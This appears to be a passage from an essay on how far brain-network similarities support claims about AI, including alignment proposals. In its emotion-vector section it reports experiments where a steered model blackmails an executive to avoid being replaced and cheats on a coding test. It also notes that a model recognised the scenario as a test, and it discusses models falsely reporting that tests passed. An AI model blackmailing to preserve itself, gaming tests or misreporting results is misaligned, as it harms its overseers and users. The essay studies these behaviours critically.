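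The comparison also included only cases in which the model's match with the brain had fallen but its ability to predict words had not. So these models could lose a good part of their match and still do the job they were originally trained for, at least on this text. That is hard to reconcile with the match being "necessary", though it could still be a useful sign of what a model knows.

### Brain-tuning

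Brain-tuning means training a model further on brain recordings to strengthen its match to them. Merlin and Toneva's brain-tuned models beat their controls in every combination of model and recordings, with the clearest gains in grammar and meaning. But the controls had been trained on scrambled scans, which might have harmed them slightly, so the original, untuned models are a more useful comparison. Brain-tuned models did better than the originals in most cases and worse in some.

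Speech models seem promising candidates for further training on brain recordings, since Oota and colleagues found that these models' match with the brain's language regions disappeared once simple features were removed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites work in which further training on fMRI responses to stories improved speech models' representation of meaning and their performance on other tasks.

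*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) used brain scans of ten adults judging 70 logic problems containing invented words. A typical problem states that all blons are pink, that all pink things are young and that Ken is a blon, and asks whether Ken is pink. The participants were right 86.4% of the time, and ten language models scored between 71.4% and 97.1%.

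The match in brain regions involved in deduction was about 76% of the noise ceiling when the study mixed the two types of problem, but only about 27% within either type. Much of the match therefore came from differences between the two types.

The researchers then tried to correct a model's wrong answers while it was running. For each wrong answer, they took brain scans of people who had solved the problem and nudged the model's activity to better predict those scans. This eventually corrected every error in six models. The procedure checked the answer every few steps and stopped as soon as it was right, which makes the result less impressive. But random data did clearly worse than the scans under the same stopping rule, so the scans contributed something.

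A fairer test compares ordinary training on correct answers with and without brain data. Across the ten models, adding brain data raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with a range of 0.5 to 6.4. The gain of "up to 13%" in the abstract comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on one type of problem. It is the difference between the model's best result in five runs with brain data (83.7%) and its best in five runs without (70.5%). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites this gain as a result of steering, but it came from further training.

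The scans may also have contained some of the answers. People in the scanner judged each problem "true" or "false" and pressed one of two buttons, and the regions Xiao and colleagues used include the precentral gyrus, which contains the area that controls hand movements. Brain activity from correctly solved problems could therefore have roughly indicated the right answers. However, they report that the scans worked better as a training target than representations built from the answers themselves. They also got gains with a second set of recordings, from people comparing pairs of images.

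The average gain of 2.2 points is probably real, but small. It shows that brain recordings can be a useful extra source of training data, but it doesn't show whether the models now reason more like people.

### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

Vision researchers had tried borrowing from the brain more directly. Image-recognition networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image's pixels that are too small for a person to notice but make the network mislabel the picture. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (Dapello et al., 2020) reported that networks that better matched the monkey's primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, tended to resist such attacks better.

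They then built a front end that imitated this area and put it before a standard network. The front end had a fixed set of filters, each responding to edges of a certain width and angle, and their settings were based on recordings from real neurons. It also copied two types of cell from the area and added random noise, since a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. On a combined test of attacks and ordinary image damage, such as blur, the new networks beat the standard ones by 18% and the best existing defences by 3%.

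Later tests made the reasons look less specific to the visual cortex. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), Dapello, Feather and colleagues found that the noise was a surprisingly effective part of the defence. It made the network's responses to a picture and its attacked version overlap, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. Noise also protected a network that processed sounds. Networks trained directly on attacked images became robust too, but their internal activity suggested a different mechanism.

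In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained towards brain-like activity. These networks relied more on the coarse features of a picture and less on fine detail, and so did robust networks trained without brain data. Blurring the pictures first gave some protection against both attacks and ordinary damage.

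### Inspiration and transfer

An engineer who borrows an idea from the brain only needs it to work. To show that a finding about the brain transfers, she would also have to show that it holds in the network, including the reason the feature helps. Noise made the vision networks harder to attack, but neurons may be noisy simply because living cells are unreliable, in which case the engineers made use of something that is a defect in the brain.

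If a front end protects a network for the same reason that people are hard to fool, it should also withstand new kinds of attack. But if it works because its noise disrupts the attacker's calculations, an attacker who averages over the noise may still fool the network.

To test whether something borrowed from the brain helps because it is brain-like, researchers can replace it with something that has the same useful property but no connection to a brain. Blurring is such a substitute for brain-like vision networks, and training on another network's activity would be one for brain-tuning. If the substitute works equally well, the brain was a good source of ideas, but resemblance to it doesn't explain the benefit.

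A finding that clearly holds in both brains and neural networks can have different causes in each. One proposed reason for the brain's specialised regions is that firing neurons uses a lot of energy, and specialisation saves energy by keeping most neurons inactive during any one task. Han and colleagues point out that nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, yet the models became specialised. A need to save energy is therefore not necessary for specialisation, although it may still be part of the reason brains have it.

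They suggest that specialisation instead prevents interference, because learning one skill could otherwise disturb the neurons that support another. This explanation would apply to both brains and models, but their experiment didn't test it. Researchers could train one set of networks on a single kind of problem and another on many, then see whether separate groups of neurons form only in the second set. They couldn't run that experiment on people, so the best evidence about why brains are specialised may have to come from neural networks.

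## What can such claims support in AI alignment?

People who work on AI alignment most want to know how a system will behave when nobody can check its work, or when it has become more powerful than the people who made it. Arguments from brains appeal to them because they can't easily test this in advance, and humans are the only highly capable agents we have long experience with. Some people expect brain-like models to be safer, and others hope to give AI good motives by copying how people acquire theirs. Describing a model with words like "desperation" can also lead people to assume that it has the same state a person does, and some may take a similarity between a model and a brain as a sign that the model has subjective experience.

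### Would a more brain-like model be safer?

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make a detailed case that it could be. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate with one another.
2. They can do this because of how their brains are built and how they learn.
3. An AI system that resembles the brain more closely will share these abilities.
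4. An AI system with these abilities will be safer.

This argument needs a mechanism claim about whatever makes people robust or cooperative, so a brain score isn't enough. It also needs an intervention claim that strengthening this mechanism in a network would improve the network's behaviour as it would a person's.

The roadmap evaluates eight proposals, which would take very different things from the brain. Two would simulate a whole brain, either from recordings of its activity or from detailed maps of its cells and connections. Two would copy what the brain represents, by reverse-engineering its senses or by training AI on brain data. Two concern goals, and researchers would either infer which quantities the brain learns to maximise or train AI on a series of tasks modelled on evolution. The other two are to build better models of human thinking and to examine networks with neuroscientists'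 methods. Borrowing methods is the easiest to justify, because researchers can check directly whether a method works on a network. But Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI researchers may already have adopted many of the useful ones.

Mineault and colleagues also ask whether humans are safe at all. People wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of a brain would have the same faults. They therefore want to copy only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds. This is sensible, but it makes the argument harder to complete, because an engineer can't select a feature without knowing which mechanism produces it and whether it works without the rest of the brain. The ability to understand other minds is also as useful for deceiving people as for caring for them.

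The evidence is best for robust perception. Adversarial attacks that fool image-recognition networks hardly affect people, so people have something the networks lack. The front end modelled on the visual cortex made networks harder to fool, although noise and coarse features could explain much of the benefit. Those researchers at least measured the property they cared about, which was how often an attack succeeded.

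A model's match to the brain's language or visual areas is very weak evidence about its values. If two people read a plan to rob a bank, both have to understand it, even if one wants to stop it and the other wants to carry it out, so their language areas should respond similarly. A driver has to see a pedestrian whether he means to avoid her or hit her. Models with good and bad aims should therefore match these areas about equally well. If they do, a match should barely change our opinion of a model's aims. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model to help users and another to deceive them, then comparing how well each copy matches these areas.

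Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to values in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They trained three kinds of older language model on people's moral judgements, brain scans of people doing moral reasoning, or both. The models' brain scores did not significantly improve. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that the models could better predict scans of moral reasoning, and people who reason about the same moral question often reach opposite conclusions.

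In 2024 Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear case in which training on brain data had improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety. Follow-up work has mostly concerned ability rather than safety. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* mentions the hope that brain-like models will be safer, but tests only their language abilities. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that models matched the brain up to 50% better and improved on tasks involving meaning.

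Brain scores are not a good guide to a network's goals. Mineault and colleagues plotted scores on nine visual benchmarks and found that they had hardly risen in six years. Possible reasons they give are that the networks are too alike, that the scores don't separate them well, and that small changes in method alter the rankings. They also cite a study in which a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. If brain scores can't distinguish between those two goals, they are unlikely to distinguish a kind goal from a selfish one.

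Brain data would also have to offer something that researchers can't get more easily by asking people. Speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. In the roadmap's survey of brain-reading methods, the best rate for decoding speech from implanted electrodes was about 13 bits per second, and fMRI reached about 7. So brain data are worth collecting mainly when they contain something people can't express. When researchers want to learn about people's values, such data can also mislead them, because a reaction that shows up only in a scanner may be a prejudice that the person rejects on reflection.

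In a section of the roadmap, Anthony Zador proposes training AI through stages that resemble evolution, from movement up to cooperation and language. He illustrates the advantage with a search. Finding the one right sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices could take $2^{20}$ attempts, or about a million. Four known waypoints divide it into five searches of four choices each, which take at most

$$5 \times 2^4 = 80$$

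attempts. This explains how a curriculum could make learning faster, but it assumes that someone knows waypoints on the way to a safe system. Zador calls the hoped-for result "AI domestication", and points out that dogs get on with people partly because both are social mammals with common neural circuits. Dogs and people inherited those circuits from a common ancestor, whereas an AI would have to arrive at something similar independently. Dogs have also never been more powerful than their owners.

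### Can engineers copy the way people acquire motives?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has spent years on a more specific proposal. His argument, most recently in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), has these steps:

1. Some people develop good motives, such as compassion and honesty.
2. These motives come from inborn rewards combined with learning.
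3. Engineers may one day build an AI that learns much as the brain does, and they could give it modified versions of those rewards.
4. That AI could then develop good motives too.

This is an intervention claim, because it assumes that the same kind of reward would have the same kind of effect in two different learners. It doesn't assume that today's language models share the brain's mechanism, and Byrnes doesn't expect them to reach true general intelligence. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk concedes that if they do reach it, his account of the brain won't tell us much about AI safety. The most capable systems today are language models, so the value of his work for AI safety depends largely on a different kind of AI reaching general intelligence instead.

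Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In *Two subsystems* (2026), he estimates that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up over 90% of the brain and learns from scratch during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn and supplies the rewards that shape learning.

Genes can't specify a reward for impressing a colleague, because nobody is born with the concept of a colleague. Byrnes suggests that circuits called Thought Assessors solve this problem by learning which thoughts come before an inborn reaction. Asterisk gives the example of laughter. A baby laughs when it senses mild danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it. A Thought Assessor learns to predict this reaction from more and more abstract thoughts, until a joke can trigger laughter.

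Byrnes proposes two main rewards behind social motives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when someone we admire thinks well of us, and over time it leads to pride in being a certain kind of person. He thinks people also have inborn rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for provoking them, and he would leave these rewards out of an AI.

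He wants both rewards because he expects Sympathy Reward alone to go badly. An AI that cared only about pleasure might put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AI value honesty and respect for what people want.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that people are honest partly because they might get caught, so a vastly more powerful AI would have no reason to be honest. Byrnes replies that people can also be proud of honesty itself, and that some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom can catch them. But people with unchecked power often behave badly. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who stayed fairly humble through 30 years in power in Singapore, but admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute. He concludes that motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, though only under certain conditions, and one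 politician is very little evidence about what those conditions are.

An AI's wish for a happy world could also slowly outweigh its respect for social norms. It might change the norms a little at a time until people accepted the heroin drips. Byrnes answers that a far-sighted AI would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. He adds that a very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and a very strong one would override the AI's other motivations, so some strength in between should be useful without dominating them. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the effect might switch abruptly from negligible to overwhelming, or a strength that is safe for a weak AI might be dangerous in a strong one. Byrnes himself treats the right setting as an open question.

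An AI that seeks approval may also learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest because it only has to predict how listeners react. Because of this risk, Byrnes prefers an AI that dislikes being confused, enjoys understanding things, and comes to take pride in sharing what is true. He bases this partly on his own temperament and says the details are still hazy.

A critic could also doubt that inborn rewards account for most of human morality, since children may absorb a good deal of it from the culture around them. Byrnes agrees that human instincts have always operated in a human body and culture, at human speed, and he warns against simply copying them.

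### Tracing the process from reward to motive

Comparative process tracing can show where the argument is most likely to fail. The source is the human brain and the target is an AI that doesn't exist yet. The table divides Byrnes's account into stages.

| Stage | Evidence in brains | What researchers could compare in an AI | What a difference could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inborn circuit detects a person | The superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, quickly detects faces and threats | Engineers can build and test detectors for faces and voices | The AI cares about dolls, or ignores some people |
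| The learner forms concepts of other people's feelings | People clearly have such concepts, but no complete model of human emotions exists | Researchers can look for the concepts inside the network | The reward follows smiles and not happiness |
| A Thought Assessor links the concepts to an inborn signal | Circuits in songbirds and fruit flies are suggestive, but nobody has confirmed the human version | Researchers can inspect the link and repeat the check as the AI learns | The link stops fitting once the concepts change |
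| Another person's happiness or approval produces reward | Mice have hypothalamic circuits for loneliness; the proposed human circuits for sympathy and approval are hypotheses | Engineers choose the reward formula themselves | A reward with no upper limit favours extreme plans |
| Learning turns the reward into a lasting motive | Adults have such motives, but their upbringing also shaped them | Researchers can train many copies under different conditions | The AI wants to seem kind |
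| The motive lasts when the AI has far more power than people | Only loose parallels, such as the conduct of rulers | Researchers can't safely create the full situation | The conclusion fails, however well the earlier stages match |

In the aflatoxin case, researchers already understood the process in rats well and used limited human evidence to check the important stages. The system Byrnes argues from is poorly understood. Much of the evidence comes from mice, birds and flies, so those findings must transfer to people before they can transfer from people to AI.

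Steel's shortcut is to compare a late stage, where earlier differences should show up, but in AI alignment the evidence is weakest for the late stages. An AI could match people at every stage that researchers can test and still differ at the last one, just as macaques and people matched at the TGN1412 receptor but differed in what happened next. An AI that can change its own learning process also raises the problem of the Malaysian village, because the process that researchers traced may no longer be the one at work.

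Even the reward stage is hard to read from a brain. Mineault and colleagues suggest estimating the brain's rewards from dopamine signals. Rearranging the temporal-difference formula gives

$$r_t = \delta_t + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a friend's unexpected smile produces a prediction error of 1, with no value expected beforehand and $\gamma$ equal to 1. If the smile is rewarding in itself and leads to nothing further, $r_t$ is 1 and the later value is 0. If the smile matters only because a favour usually follows, $r_t$ is 0 and the later value is 1. The dopamine signal is the same in both cases, but in the first the person cares about her friend and in the second she wants something from him. An experimenter could try to tell the cases apart by making sure no favour ever follows, since a response that depends on favours should then fade.

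Copying the form of the reward also matters. Many of the brain's rewards shrink as a need is met. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once a person is no longer thirsty. Standard AI training uses a fixed reward. Mineault and colleagues argue that an AI with drives like thirst would gain less and less from pursuing one goal without limit. This is plausible, but food never becomes completely unrewarding to people, and we don't know whether sympathy is closer to thirst or to hunger in this respect.

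Byrnes thinks the scenario he is planning for would probably end in human extinction. He doesn't claim that his plan would work, and hopes only to find one that is better than none. His account is a reasonable source of hypotheses about the brain and reward design, but it can't yet justify trusting an AI just because engineers built it to match that account.

### Is a model's "desperation" the same as a person's?

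When researchers find activity in a model that goes with a psychological word, a common line of reasoning is:

1. Some pattern of activity in the model accompanies text about desperation.
2. Strengthening the pattern makes the model behave as a desperate person might.
3. The model can therefore be desperate, and other facts about desperate people apply to it.

The first two steps can be true without the third. To transfer further facts about people to models, a researcher would need a mechanism claim, or at least an intervention claim that she had tested in both.

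Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. For each emotion $e$ they calculated

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

where $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activity at one layer during the stories about that emotion, and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. The result is an "emotion vector".

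The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In otherwise identical user messages about taking Tylenol, the vector for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The vectors are also arranged somewhat as people arrange emotions. Across 45 emotions, their main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. This supports a representation claim, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't find it very surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might show something similar.

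To steer the model, they added a multiple of a vector to its activity $h$ while it was running:

$$h' = h + s\,N\,\frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert}$$

Here $N$ is the typical size of the activity at that layer, so a strength $s$ of 0.05 adds a push 5% of that size. They did this in two kinds of test. In one, an AI email assistant learns that a company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating, but a shortcut happens to work on the test lists.

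| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the situation as a test.

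These effects are large, and steering in opposite directions had opposite results, so it is unlikely that steering simply damaged the model. This is good evidence that the pattern called "desperate" influences what this model does. When the researchers steered the model towards it in the programming test, the model cheated more often without any sign of emotion in its text, so someone who read only the output would have missed the cause.

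The word "desperation" also suggests things that the experiments didn't find. A person's desperation usually lasts a while, belongs to that person, and involves the body. The model has no heartbeat or stress hormones. Its vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier that seemed to detect a lasting emotional state, but on ordinary documents it responded to messy, unemotional text. They point out that a model can draw on earlier text at any point, so it may behave consistently without any lasting state.

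Other emotions had less intuitive effects. Pushes towards "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, while a push away from "nervous" increased it. With a strong push towards "angry", the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no leverage. A strong push away from "calm" often had the same result. A researcher who counted only blackmail would have recorded these runs as an improvement.

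The human side of the comparison relies mostly on intuition. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the effects fit how we would expect emotions to influence a person, but they didn't run matching experiments on people. The model was also trained on many stories in which desperate characters do terrible things, so it may have learned how writers portray desperation rather than how desperate people behave. To test this, researchers could find a way in which desperate people differ from the stereotype and check which the model resembles.

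Other work suggests that emotion vectors are common in language models but not identical across them. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) examined nine models from five families. Steering changed behaviour in models with as few as 124 million parameters, but their emotion representations were structured differently from those in the largest models. Steering could also make a multilingual model switch to Chinese or another model produce emoji, so a vector named after an emotion can represent more than that emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that, as with grammar, finding information about an emotion in a model's activity doesn't show that the model's output depends on it.

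Word choice can hide these distinctions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) describes steering as a way to shift a model's "internal affective state". Its examples are texts that the model rewrote with a different emotion. "Changed the emotional tone of the text" would describe the same result without implying that the model had a mood.

For some safety purposes, the likeness to people doesn't matter. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring models for strong activity in vectors such as "desperate". This only requires the vector to predict bad behaviour in the model being monitored, whatever its label. Arguing that developers should train models to be calm because calm people behave better does require a transfer from people to models. In the experiments, pushing the model towards "calm" also made it more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. And training a model not to express distress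 might only teach it to conceal the underlying activity.

"Deception" combines several claims that researchers should test separately. Suppose a model reports that a program passed every test when one test failed. The model may not have registered the failure, or it may have repeated the kind of report that programmers usually write. It would be deceptive in something like the human sense if it had registered the failure and wrote the false report to mislead the user. Mineault and colleagues hope that looking inside models will help distinguish deception from ignorance and the repetition of errors. Researchers could check whether the model's activity contains the failed result, and whether changing that information changes the report. They could then vary whether the user can check the result. If the model makes false reports only when the user can't check, "deception" is a fair description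 of its behaviour. That still wouldn't show that the model has the guilt or nervousness that sometimes gives human liars away.

### Is a brain match evidence of experience?

A language model's activity can predict brain activity in people who are listening or reading. Those people are having experiences, but the prediction doesn't show that the model has them too. Showing that would require a mechanism claim about whatever produces experience in the brain, and scientists don't agree on what that is. The evidence supports only prediction claims and a few representation claims.

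Fixed word lists and networks with random weights also predict brain activity to some extent, but hardly anyone thinks a word list has experiences. The language areas, where language models match the brain best, may not be the right place to look for consciousness. Kean and colleagues' two patients with profound aphasia could still solve difficult puzzles, and there is no reason to doubt that they were conscious.

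A poor match would be equally uninformative about whether a model has experiences. An octopus brain would probably match a human one badly, but that wouldn't show that octopuses feel nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave open whether models have experiences, and their results don't depend on the answer. How well a model matches a brain should hardly change anyone's opinion on the question.

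### How much evidence does each use need?

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what she will do with the claim. Suppose that acting on it brings a benefit $B$ if it is true and a cost $C$ if it is false, and that $p$ is the probability that it is true. Acting is worthwhile on average if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a false lead wastes one week and a good one saves ten, a researcher should follow any lead with more than about a 9% chance of being right. If wrongly trusting an AI system would do a thousand times more harm than rightly trusting it would do good, she needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the system is trustworthy. A match between a network and brain recordings can easily be enough to justify following a lead, but it is nowhere near enough to justify trusting a system. Better recordings wouldn't change that, because systems with good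 and bad aims could match the brain equally well.

Developers can also get evidence about safety by testing the AI system itself, including in situations where it could gain by misbehaving, so they don't have to rely on the brain. Such tests have gaps too, as when a model recognised the blackmail scenario, but a resemblance to the brain doesn't fill them.

| Use of the claim | What a mistake would cost | Least evidence needed |
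|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | A few days or weeks of work | A plausible reason to expect similarity, such as a shared task; no brain match is necessary |
| Choosing experiments | Scanner or computing time, and the experiments that researchers didn't run | A prediction or representation claim that survives simple controls, and an experiment whose result would differ if the two systems worked differently |
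| Designing training | A less capable model, or bad behaviour that the training conceals | A benefit in the network itself, compared with the same training without brain data or with a non-brain substitute, and tests for side effects; if the design relies on a human motive, also evidence on the late stages of the process |
| Serving as evidence that a system is safe | Serious and perhaps irreversible harm | An intervention claim about the specific safety property, tested in that system in its current form and under realistic conditions, alongside direct safety tests that don't rely on the brain at all |
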